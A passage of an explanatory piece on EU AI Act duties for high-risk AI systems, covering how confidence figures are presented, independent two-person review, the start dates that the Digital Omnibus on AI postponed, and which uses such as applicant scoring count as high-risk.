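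Neither article prescribes a format, so the law doesn't require counts, intervals or a separate severity scale. But if a provider displayed "93%" without explaining what it was a percentage of, it would struggle to argue that users could interpret the figure correctly. The two-person rule depends on the two people checking "separately", because a second person who has seen the first one's answer adds less evidence.

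These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety rules already cover.

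A filter that only screens chatbot messages would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list doesn't include content moderation as such. If the company used a similar model to score job applicants, it would have to meet both articles from December 2027.
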